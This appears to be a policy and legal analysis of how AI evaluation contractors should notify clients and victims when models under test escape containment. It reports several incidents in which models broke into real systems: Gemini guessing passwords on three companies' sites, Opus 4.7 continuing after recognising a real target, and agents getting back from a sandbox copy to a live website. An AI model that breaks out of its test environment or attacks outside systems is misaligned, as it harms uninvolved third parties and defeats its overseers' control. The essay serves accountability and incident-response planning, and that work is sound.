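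An evaluation contractor's conduct fits both sections well. Running an attacking model over an open connection creates a risk of break-ins, whether or not anyone was careless in leaving it open. The contractor can close the connection, but only the victim can replace its passwords, so reasonable care would almost certainly include warning the victim. The client is in a similar position because it supplied the model.

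The harm fits much less well, because the Restatements define physical harm as injury to people or damage to land or tangible property. Stolen passwords and copied chats are neither. Deleted records are more debatable, and US courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as damage to tangible property.

A victim might instead sue for its financial losses, but states differ on when negligence law allows that. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage facility recover lost income. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees of a medical centre sue after criminals stole their records and used them to file false tax returns. It reasoned that the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it without adequate security. A company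 that lost only money and data to a model might have a decent claim in Pennsylvania and a much weaker one in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based.

The victim would also have to show that the late warning caused further harm. If a criminal used one of the stolen passwords in September, a warning in July might have prevented it. If nothing more happened after the test ended, the victim could still complain about the break-in, but not about the late warning.

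These limits matter less if a model reaches a hospital's equipment or a water company's controls. A continuing risk to patients or customers is clearly physical harm, and a contractor that knew of the risk and said nothing would have little defence under either section.

### Tarasoff and the limits of professional confidence

A contractor might reply that it promised its client confidentiality. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court considered a therapist's promise of confidentiality to a patient, which is weightier than a contractor's promise to a client.

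In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months after the conversation.

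The court allowed her parents to sue the therapists. It held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the intended victim, telling others likely to pass on the warning, or calling the police. The court accepted that treatment depends on confidentiality, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients would avoid treatment or hold back during it, and that more violence might follow.

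The therapists' duty came from their relationship with the patient, even though they had not created the danger. A contractor has far more control over a model under test than a therapist has over a patient. The court was also flexible about how to protect the victim, so telling GitHub or PyPI might count as reasonable care if the platform is likely to reach people whom the contractor can't.

But *Tarasoff* concerned a threat to someone's life, and the therapist knew about it before the attack. A contractor usually finds a break-in days or months afterwards, when the remaining danger is probably to data. The victim must also be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn after a young offender threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. By that reasoning, a contractor would have to warn the security company that ran the PyPI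 package, but perhaps not owners it could not identify.

California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases involving serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states adopted different rules. The Texas Supreme Court, for example, declined to adopt a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999).

A court is therefore unlikely to apply Tarasoff directly to stolen passwords. The case is more useful as an answer to the claim that a promise of secrecy settles whether to warn the victim. The danger in a typical containment failure is much smaller than in Tarasoff, but the contractor would also have to reveal less. The victim mostly needs facts about its own systems and can act on them without learning what the client's model scored or when it will go on sale.

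### Why silence can look safer

A company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about. A good notice tells the victim when the break-in happened, what damage it did and who was responsible, so a cautious lawyer might advise the contractor to say as little as possible. None of Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic replied when Martin asked whether victims were considering legal action or the police had been in touch. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* also reported that it was unclear whether any law enforcement agency or regulator had opened an investigation.

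Criminal liability for an honest mistake seems fairly unlikely under current law. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An engineer who wrongly believed that a test was sealed did not intend to access anyone's computer. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. The risk grows if staff keep a test running after they learn that the model is attacking real systems. Neither law was written with AI models in mind, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat a case in which a model recognised its target as real and carried on, as Opus 4.7 did.

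The rules may become stricter. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make AI agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A contractor that runs a client's model might count as an operator. Such a law would give contractors a stronger reason to contain their tests, but also a stronger reason to hide failures, unless it was more lenient toward those who promptly warned victims.

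Silence also carries legal risks. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim that meets the other conditions for suing can do so within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so a company that says nothing may only postpone the lawsuit. The victim's lawyers could also use the delay to argue that the company knew it had done something wrong.

Hiding a breach can be a crime. In 2016, while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security, hackers stole the data of about 57 million people from the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. A contractor with no investigation under way, and perhaps no crime to conceal, would face much less legal risk than Sullivan did. That risk could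 increase if the contractor lied to an investigator or paid a victim to keep quiet.

Despite the pressure to stay silent, Anthropic contacted its victims four days after it started its review, and AISI contacted the people its test had affected. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because companies that kept a break-in secret would not appear in the record.

### The contractor, the client or a named lead

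The contractor is well placed to notify victims because it can see every client's runs. But it may not have the full transcripts, and a victim that has never heard of it could mistake its message for a scam. A small contractor may also have to help several victims while it is still searching its logs.

The client has the transcripts, more staff and a name people recognise. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible, which is a good attitude toward a victim. But if three clients' models attacked the same site, the owner might get three incomplete notices, or none if each client assumed another had sent one.

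The contractor and the client could easily each assume that the other will tell the companies harmed. The contractor may reason that the client owns the model and has the lawyers and the press office, while the client may reason that the contractor made the mistake and knows which site was involved. Public statements from 2026 show how such a misunderstanding could persist. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that the "affected parties" had been notified, which could mean the AI developers, the hacked companies or both. Google's security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, said, "We ensured the three entities were made aware." She did not specify who contacted them, although Sabin reported that it was her team. The Record found nothing in Irregular's August post about whether anyone had told the victims.

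John Darley and Bibb Latané measured a similar effect in individuals in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students listening over an intercom heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening. If two listeners each independently have a 62% chance of seeking help, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, almost the same as for one listener who thinks they are alone.

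Companies have procedures and lawyers, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a contractor would fail to call. But they are some reason to think that a contract making both parties responsible may work no better than a contract naming only one. A better contract would name a lead to notify the victim and require the other party to check that it did. If the lead succeeds 85% of the time and the checker catches 85% of the lead's failures, the victim is notified in about 98% of cases. The real gain would be smaller if both parties tend to fail for the same reason, such as a wrong address.

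The client should usually lead, because it has the transcript and the victim is more likely to believe it. If more than one client's model reached the same victim, the contractor should lead, since nobody else can give the full account. Either way, the arrangement could work like this:

1. Whoever identifies a victim tells the other party the same day.
2. The lead contacts the victim within 24 hours, with whatever it knows.
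3. The lead sends the backup the name of the person it reached and the time.
4. If the backup has no such confirmation after 48 hours, it contacts the victim itself.

Neither a statement such as "We are handling it" nor a copy of an unanswered email would count as confirmation. If neither party can reach the victim, both would keep trying and bring in a web host, a platform or a national cyber response team. The worst likely result is that a victim gets two calls about the same break-in.

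### Google's decision not to publish

Telling a victim and telling the public serve different purposes, and Google did only the first. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google did not make the incidents public when Irregular told it about them, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

Google's main reason was that it did not consider the break-ins an example of misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), citing reporting by The Verge and the Journal, recounts that Google called them "mistaken identity". Google said Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped when it recognised that they were real. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," Adkins said. She also compared the episode to her team's routine reporting of problems in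 other people's systems, even ones as simple as a weak password.

The case for telling only the affected companies, and not the public, has some merit. The companies could protect themselves once they knew what had happened, and Google said they had suffered no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Gemini had not retrieved any information from them. Security teams also routinely find weak passwords without announcing it publicly.

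The comparison with reporting a weak password is unconvincing, though. Security researchers are normally expected not to break into a stranger's system to prove a point, whereas Gemini guessed passwords until one worked. The Verge noted that Adkins did not explain why breaking containment and targeting outsiders was not misalignment. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, thought the wider problem was that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks".

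A developer's early judgement about misalignment is a poor test for whether to publish. Anthropic, for example, revised its judgement of its own incidents after further study. Google may still be right about Gemini, but it has published no transcripts and has not identified which Gemini model was involved, so outsiders have to rely on Google's account of what the model believed and when it stopped.

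Google also benefited from other companies' openness, because OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted the search that uncovered the open connection. If OpenAI had decided that its incident did not require public disclosure, Google might not have learned about the three companies until much later, and the companies might never have found out.

Silence also misled people trying to judge how common the problem was. OpenAI and Google had already heard from Irregular about incidents of their own when the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was a careful reading of what was public.

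In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, two days before Google's confirmation, a coalition of advocacy groups complained that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The coalition, which included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and Consumer Reports, called for mandatory independent audits. That is much more than publishing testing incidents, but Google's delay helped the coalition's case.

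### Publishing once victims are safe

The best argument against publishing every incident is that it could punish the companies that search hardest for them. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and readers may conclude that its models are worse. Readers could also face too many reports to follow. If OpenAI had made a separate announcement about each of the 100 or more organisations it notified, the serious cases would have been hard to find among the minor ones.

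Both problems are better reasons to choose a sensible reporting format than to stay silent. A company could report minor cases together, with the number of transcripts it searched, and separately describe each case in which a model got into someone else's system. Google's three incidents would have needed a page at most. TechSpot instead ran a headline saying that Google "kept it quiet for months".

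AISI's report shows what outsiders need. As The Record noted, it named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents and when they were detected, and committed to an independent review. Irregular wrote of "several" cases and "a handful". It also argued that because these came from one scenario, they were not materially separate incidents, however many third parties they had affected. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents can be separate even if they share a cause, and added that no outside reader could test anything in Irregular's post. He is plainly right about the counting from the victims' side, since each company has its own passwords to change. A public account should give the number of victims as well as the number of faults.

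Victims should hear before the public does. On the seven-day timetable adapted from software disclosure, a victim that got a call on day 2 would have five days to change its passwords before anything became public. The caller should ask the victim to confirm the change, but can't check by trying the old password, because that would be another break-in.

Some victims will take longer to answer, and some never will. A public account can be published before they do, as long as it leaves out anything that would help another intruder. Anthropic made a reasonable compromise when it promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week but held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

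The PyPI package is an exception because some of the people who ran it could learn of the danger only from a public notice. Withholding its name to protect them would have left them at risk.

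## Confidentiality between contractor, clients and victims

An evaluation contractor has usually promised each client that it will keep what it learns secret. That promise makes it harder to warn victims, who may need extracts from a client's transcripts, than to warn other clients, who mostly need facts about the contractor's own test environment. A contractor with only two or three clients will also find it hard to keep them anonymous, since each can guess who the others are.

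### What a notice could give away

| Information | Whom it could hurt | How |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model's existence or abilities | The client developing it | Competitors learn what is coming, and perhaps when |
| Which client had an incident | That client | Rivals can guess that its release may slip or that its test results are unreliable |
| The design of a test | The contractor and all its clients | A developer could train a model on the scenario, which would make the test useless |
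| How a model got into a victim's systems | The victim | Someone else could get in the same way |
| What the contractor knew, and when | The contractor | A victim or client could use it in a lawsuit |

Contractors also have information to keep private from their clients. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on external testing has focused on developers' security and overlooked evaluators' privacy, and that without this privacy it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results.

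Protecting test designs can make a containment failure harder to investigate. OpenAI has given some outside testers "zero-data retention" where they needed it, which normally means that the developer does not store the tester's prompts or the model's answers. The developer, as the client, then has no transcripts to search, and the contractor may hold the only copy. A contractor under this arrangement should offer the client the transcripts of the runs on its model along with the first notice.

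### What evaluators' contracts say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The tester must keep these things confidential:

- what it learns about OpenAI's business, technology, customers and suppliers while doing the work;
- the work it produces for OpenAI;
- the outputs of models that OpenAI has not released;
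- the terms of the agreement itself.

The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval before it publishes research based on the work. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The same excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order if the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

None of the excerpts makes an exception for warning other clients or victims. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full agreements may contain such an exception. Irregular's terms may also differ, although OpenAI lists the firm's assessment of GPT-5 among the work it reviewed before publication.

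These terms probably would not stop a contractor from telling its other clients about an open connection, because a fault in the contractor's own network is not information about OpenAI. This is less clear if a client found the fault, as Anthropic did in July. The contractor should then test the connection itself, so that it can report its own findings rather than the client's. Irregular evidently did not consider its contracts an obstacle, since it told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs.

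Warning a victim is harder under this wording. The passwords that a model took appear in its output, which is confidential if the model is unreleased. The exception for disclosures required by law helps little unless a law clearly requires the contractor to warn the victim. A contractor that followed the excerpts strictly would therefore need the client's permission to tell a company which of its passwords the model had stolen.

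Developers seem to apply such terms more leniently than the wording allows. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both organisations understood informally that the review would check for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

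Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a comment that its earlier report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. He wrote that the omissions did not affect the conclusions. After a containment failure, though, a model's reasoning can be the most important evidence, as it was for Opus 4.7.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published its report on OpenAI's o1 model after a similar review. In all these examples, publication was planned and both sides had time to negotiate. An informal understanding is less reliable for an emergency notice, because a client has most reason to insist on its formal rights when the news is embarrassing.

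### Separating clients without hiding a shared fault

Contractors also protect clients by limiting what their own staff can see. In February, METR (2026) described its system, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know its abilities, testing schedule or developer. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Only they can see the model's outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code.

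Restricting each team to its own client's information limits the damage from a careless remark or a hacked account. At a contractor with several clients, it could also prevent anyone from noticing the same strange connection in two clients' logs. If staff copy the test environment for each client, every copy inherits any fault in the original, and there may be no team with permission to check them all.

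A contractor can keep a register of the network settings, machine images and scenarios used in each evaluation, with clients listed by codename. When someone finds a fault, one person with access to the register can look up every exposed client without seeing a transcript or a test score. That person does need to know which developer each codename refers to, or at least how to reach its security contact.

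### What lawyers keep out of writing

In the US, two rules let a company withhold parts of an investigation from people who sue it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and its lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Courts extend it to consultants the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

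Neither rule makes the underlying facts secret, as the Supreme Court explained for attorney-client privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If a connection was open from May to July, a victim's lawyer can question an engineer about it under oath, even if the engineer has told the contractor's lawyer about it. The law firm Shumaker defends privilege because it allows candid legal analysis, which others could easily take out of context, and says the goal is not to hide adverse facts.

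In practice, privilege can discourage companies from writing the facts down at all. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) reported on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who respond to cyberattacks. They found many of the participants through insurers' lists of approved law firms and investigators, and others by reputation or recommendation. At least two of them took part in each interview, and one took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. They later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

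All 23 lawyers in the sample said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed court rulings from 2020, including one that made the bank Capital One hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach. One lawyer said about 75% of their cases had produced a written report before that ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards.

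The lawyers were also reluctant to share information because a company can lose privilege by showing protected material to outsiders. Insurers almost never received anything in writing, and some complained that what they heard by phone was wrong because it had passed through several people. Business partners commonly got short factual updates by phone, even though some had a contractual right to information. An exposed AI developer would be in much the same position as those partners.

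A phone call is a good way to alert a client, but it doesn't work well for telling them what to search for. One investigator pointed out that a client who has to block 7,000 internet addresses needs the list in writing.

Schwarcz and colleagues accept that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, and they studied companies that attackers had broken into, not companies whose own tests had harmed others. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also draws on 69 interviews, but it involved the same three researchers and apparently the same interviews, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

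Evaluation contractors probably have at least as strong an incentive to put little in writing. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that lawyers exaggerate the danger of being sued, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, but that is less reassuring for a contractor whose tests have damaged other companies.

The payment card industry has partly solved this problem by contract. A business that loses card data must let an approved investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards council. After the retailer Target lost card data in 2013, it ran a second investigation for its lawyers, and a court allowed it to keep that one privileged.

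A contractor could similarly agree to give its clients a factual record of every fault, and have its lawyers assess liability in separate documents. None of the lawyers in the study ran two investigations to protect privilege, mainly because they thought it too expensive and unnecessary. But a contractor's engineers have to work out what happened anyway, so the record would add little cost. The contractor would have to accept that a victim might obtain the record in a lawsuit. One lawyer's rule for written reports, "no adjectives, no adverbs", would suit it well.

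### What each client needs to know

| An exposed client needs | It does not need |
|---|---|
| What the fault was, and whether it is closed | Whose run revealed it |
| When the fault was open | When other clients ran their tests |
| Which environment had the fault, and which of its own runs used it | Other clients' names or models |
| What to search for, and how | Other clients' transcripts or results |

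The contractor can take almost everything in the left column from its own network settings and its record of the recipient's runs, so it can send the notice without revealing anything about another client. In the Irregular case, even the most useful search term, the real domain that matched an invented company name, came from the contractor's own scenario.

The exception is a clue from another client's transcript, such as an outside address that client's model attacked. Passing it on could reveal both that client's confidential output and the victim's identity. Replacing the address with a hash, a scrambled code that clients could compare with their own records, would not protect it. An ordinary computer could hash all of the about 4.3 billion addresses in the older IPv4 format and find the match.

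Since the contractor should be searching every client's logs for such clues anyway, it can tell each client only about the matches in that client's logs. If only the clients have the necessary records, the contractor may have to share the address. It can still leave out whose model went there, how the model got in and what it took.

### When there are only two or three clients

A notice can reveal which client it concerns even if the client's name is removed. Suppose *N* clients used the faulty environment, and the contractor tells one of them that *k* of the others had confirmed incidents. If the recipient knows who the others are but nothing else about them, the chance that any particular one had an incident is *k*/(*N* − 1).

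| Clients that used the environment | Others with confirmed incidents | Chance that a particular rival had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 20% |
| 11 | 1 | 10% |

Real recipients would often guess better than this, because developers publicly name their outside testers and rivals watch one another's release schedules. A contractor with two or three clients should therefore leave other clients' confirmed incidents out of its private notices. The recipient doesn't need to know about those incidents to search its own runs.

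The contractor has to avoid saying whether other clients were affected, even when none were. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something "reveals information by exclusion". If a contractor says in March that no other client had an incident, then refuses to comment in June, it has more or less revealed that another client had one. Using the same sentence about other clients in every notice avoids this. Irregular's refusal to tell a reporter whether more clients were affected would have revealed less if the firm had announced such a policy beforehand.

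Describing the fault still reveals something about other clients. If there are two clients and the notice says that they shared the environment, each knows that the other was exposed. Using the earlier rough estimate for a client with 10,000 runs, a rival might put the chance of an incident at 19%. That could be embarrassing, but both clients learn the same thing about each other, and they need the warning just as much when the contractor has few clients.

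The contractor should explain this risk before a client signs. A client that cannot accept it could pay for a separate environment, which would also reduce the chance of sharing a fault. Secrecy would probably not last long anyway. Anthropic, for example, published its findings three days after it notified Irregular.

Victims can publish too, and a contract between the contractor and its client does not bind them. In October 2026, AI agents in an evaluation run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) names Trajectory Labs and says that the agents accessed no private data.

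The consultant Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory Labs published its own account the same day. He says the firm had redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice got back to the live one. Neely thinks each organisation was disciplined by knowing that the other would publish. Two reports are thin evidence, as he acknowledges, and Trajectory Labs might have been open anyway. But a contractor should assume that any victim it warns may name it. It should not make the warning conditional on a promise of silence, because that would delay repairs and look like a cover-up.

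### Labels, intermediaries and legal protection

The Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, is a set of labels that tell recipients who they may share information with. RED restricts it to the individuals who receive it. AMBER+STRICT lets them share it with people in their organisation who need it, and AMBER also lets them share it with the organisation's clients. GREEN allows sharing within a wider professional community, and CLEAR allows anyone to see it.

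AMBER+STRICT suits a notice to an exposed client. RED could prevent the security contact from showing it to the engineers who have to search the transcripts, and plain AMBER could allow the developer to share it with thousands of customers. The labels are only a convention, so the contract should require both sides to follow them. It should also state that a label never prevents a report to a regulator or a warning to a victim.

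A neutral intermediary could pass on warnings without revealing who sent them. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations and preparing for incidents. The system is also meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which matters when competitors exchange information.

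All four developers affected by the Irregular incidents are members of the Frontier Model Forum, so in principle one message through the Forum could have reached them all. But Irregular is not a member, and neither are smaller developers that might share its test environment. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies rather than evaluators. The Forum is also made up of the contractor's customers, so it would not be neutral in a dispute over who left a connection open.

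Like a shared reporting form, an intermediary would help a client that finds a fault more than it would help the contractor. It would probably slow down the contractor's notices, but it could combine the records of two clients whose models attacked the same victim if neither wants to identify itself to the other.

Contractors might share more if they had stronger legal protection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for material that a company produces while responding to a cyber incident. It would cover internal technical discussions as well as advice from outsiders, and the company could show the material to insurers, regulators or business partners without losing the privilege. In return, the company would have to disclose certain standard evidence about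 the breach. Existing US laws protect some information that companies give the federal government, but Schwarcz and colleagues found in 2023 that these laws did little for sharing between private companies.

Under their proposal, a contractor could send clients its full analysis without making it easier for others to obtain in court. But they proposed this privilege for breached companies, which are usually victims themselves. After a containment failure, the contractor and its client have caused the harm, and the privilege could keep evidence from the company their test damaged. If lawmakers extend the privilege to evaluations, they should exclude anything a victim needs to understand what happened on its own systems.

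The paper also suggests limiting the use of a company's response as evidence against it. Under a similar rule in US courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence. Extending that rule to safety notices would suit containment failures better than a broad privilege, because the victim could still see the notice. But a court would have to separate the decision to send a notice, which it should not hold against the contractor, from the facts in the notice, which the victim may need to prove its case.

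### A sample contract clause

The simplest and most useful remedy is an exception for safety notices in the confidentiality agreement. A contractor needs this exception in every client's contract, since one client cannot give permission to disclose another's information. Lawyers would have to adapt the wording to the law that governs each contract.

| Clause | What it protects |
|---|---|
| 1. The Contractor may tell any client whose tests relied on a faulty component what the fault was, when it was open, which environment it affected and how to check for outside activity. | Exposed clients |
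| 2. In a notice to another client, the Contractor must not name the Client or its models, or include its transcripts or results. | The Client's identity and unreleased models |
| 3. The Contractor may give a harmed third party any information it needs to secure and repair its systems, including relevant extracts from a transcript and the name of anyone holding its data. | Victims |
| 4. These notices do not need the Client's approval. The Contractor will send the Client a copy of any notice that concerns its models. | Speed, and the Client's ability to prepare |
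| 5. Either party may report a fault to a regulator or a vulnerability coordinator. | Clients and the public, if the other party denies the fault |
| 6. The Client must not publish or train models on test designs that it receives because of a notice. | The Contractor's tests |
| 7. Neither party will treat the sending of a notice as an admission of liability. | The Contractor's legal position |

Developers are most likely to object to the third item, because a transcript extract can reveal an unreleased model's capabilities. The contractor can usually avoid that by listing the accounts, files and times involved and leaving out the model's reasoning. The seventh item binds only the two parties, so a victim could still use the notice in court.

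### A sample notice to an exposed client

This notice assumes that the contractor has confirmed the fault but has not finished searching its logs. The details are invented.

| Text | What it protects |
|---|---|
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Incident 2027-03. | All clients, by limiting who reads the notice |
| On 4 March we found that test environment C could reach the public internet. It should have been sealed. | The recipient, which learns what went wrong |
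| The connection was open from 11 February until we closed it on 4 March at 15:20 UTC. We have tested that it is closed. | The recipient, which learns how far back to search |
| You ran 2,140 tests there during that period. The attached list identifies them. | The recipient, and other clients, whose runs are not on the list |
| We have not yet searched your logs for outside connections. We will send you the results by 6 March. | The recipient, which might otherwise assume that we had found nothing |
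| Please keep all records and search your transcripts for public internet addresses and for the domain in the attachment. The domain belongs to a company unconnected with the test, so please do not visit or test the site. | Evidence, and a possible victim |
| We are notifying every client that used this environment. We never tell one client whether another had an incident. | Other clients |
| Please call your usual security contact here, on the number in your contract, to confirm that this notice is genuine. | The recipient, against a forged notice |

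The notice does not state a cause, because the contractor does not know it yet, and a wrong guess could mislead the client and be quoted in a lawsuit. If the contractor later finds that the client's model attacked someone, it should send the relevant transcripts separately, to fewer people.

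## Law, contract or voluntary practice

A confidentiality agreement that permits a contractor to send warnings does not require it to. A legislature could require every contractor to send them, clients could write the duty into their contracts, or contractors could adopt it as a professional standard. Since July 2026, campaigners, companies and officials have argued for all three approaches, though mostly with AI developers in mind.

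### The case for a statute

A statute can bind contractors whose clients never thought to ask for a notification clause. It can also protect people who have no contract with anyone involved, such as a website owner whose passwords a model took. And it stops contractors from promising fewer notices to win business from developers who find them embarrassing.

In their letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI and 19 other organisations asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The next day, ARI's president argued in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) that companies should have to report incidents in internal training and testing, as airlines and banks must report theirs. He also wanted companies to preserve the underlying logs.

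Congress could grant both requests without requiring contractors to notify every affected client. The letter does not mention notice between a contractor and its clients, and Carson would put the reporting duty on AI companies.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for laws requiring developers, services that host models, companies that deploy them, and users to secure the systems they control. An evaluation contractor might count as a user, but that would be an odd label for a firm that runs unreleased models with some safeguards off.

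Legislation can also be slow. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and its detailed reporting rule was still unfinished in September 2026. US banking regulators were faster to require notice from banks' service providers, but they already supervised the industry, and no regulator has a comparable role over AI evaluators. Many contractors may be abroad, as Irregular is. A statute could reach them indirectly by requiring developers to hire only contractors that accept the duty to notify.

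### The case for contracts

A developer can change its contract at the next renewal, or refuse to send another model until the contractor agrees to new terms. The contract can also settle details that a statute would probably leave vague, such as which tests must be sealed and whom to call at night. Large developers have the bargaining power to insist on such terms, since Irregular has about 50 staff and some of its clients are among the world's biggest companies.

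OpenAI took roughly this approach in August, when it promised to review its outside testing and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". The review would also cover internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI did not say whether a contractor would have to warn other developers.

That gap is a weakness of relying on contracts, because each client has a strong reason to demand notice for itself and much less reason to demand it for a rival. Some clients could easily end up without an adequate clause. If four clients each had an independent 80% chance of negotiating one, the chance that all four would succeed is only 41%. A contractor could avoid this by offering every client the same clause, which would also spare it from working out during an emergency what each client is entitled to.

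Contracts help victims less. English law and US courts both allow a contract to give outsiders the right to enforce one of its terms, but few companies would agree to let outsiders sue them. A victim would also need to know about the break-in to use that right.

### The case for voluntary practice

There are few evaluation contractors and their methods are changing quickly, so a detailed law might soon require the wrong precautions. There is some evidence that voluntary practice can work. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident within two days of hearing from Anthropic, although probably no statute required it to. AISI published its new security measures, hoping they would help others doing similar work.

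The US administration also leans this way. In September the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord of that day, the White House Accord, set out four commitments without dates. On 3 December the administration announced deadlines agreed with the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

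| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to have independent board members review compliance |

Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase describes the Irregular incidents well, but no evaluation contractor signed the pledges, and none of the deadlines concerns notifying clients.

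The Accord also leaves open who may carry out the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the concern is fair because a firm that ran a developer's security tests and then audited that developer's testing controls would be judging its own work.

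An independent auditor could still check whether a developer's testing contracts require notice to every exposed client. All four developers affected by the Irregular incidents signed the Accord. If they added that requirement to their January standards, it would cover much of the market without a new law.

### Standards that exist so far

Irregular's planned white paper would be the obvious place for evaluators to set their own standard. In August, Irregular said the paper would discuss internet access and good practice in setting up evaluations. Irregular also called separately for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate and share information. It does not appear to have published the white paper by early December, so it is not yet clear whether the paper will cover notice to clients.

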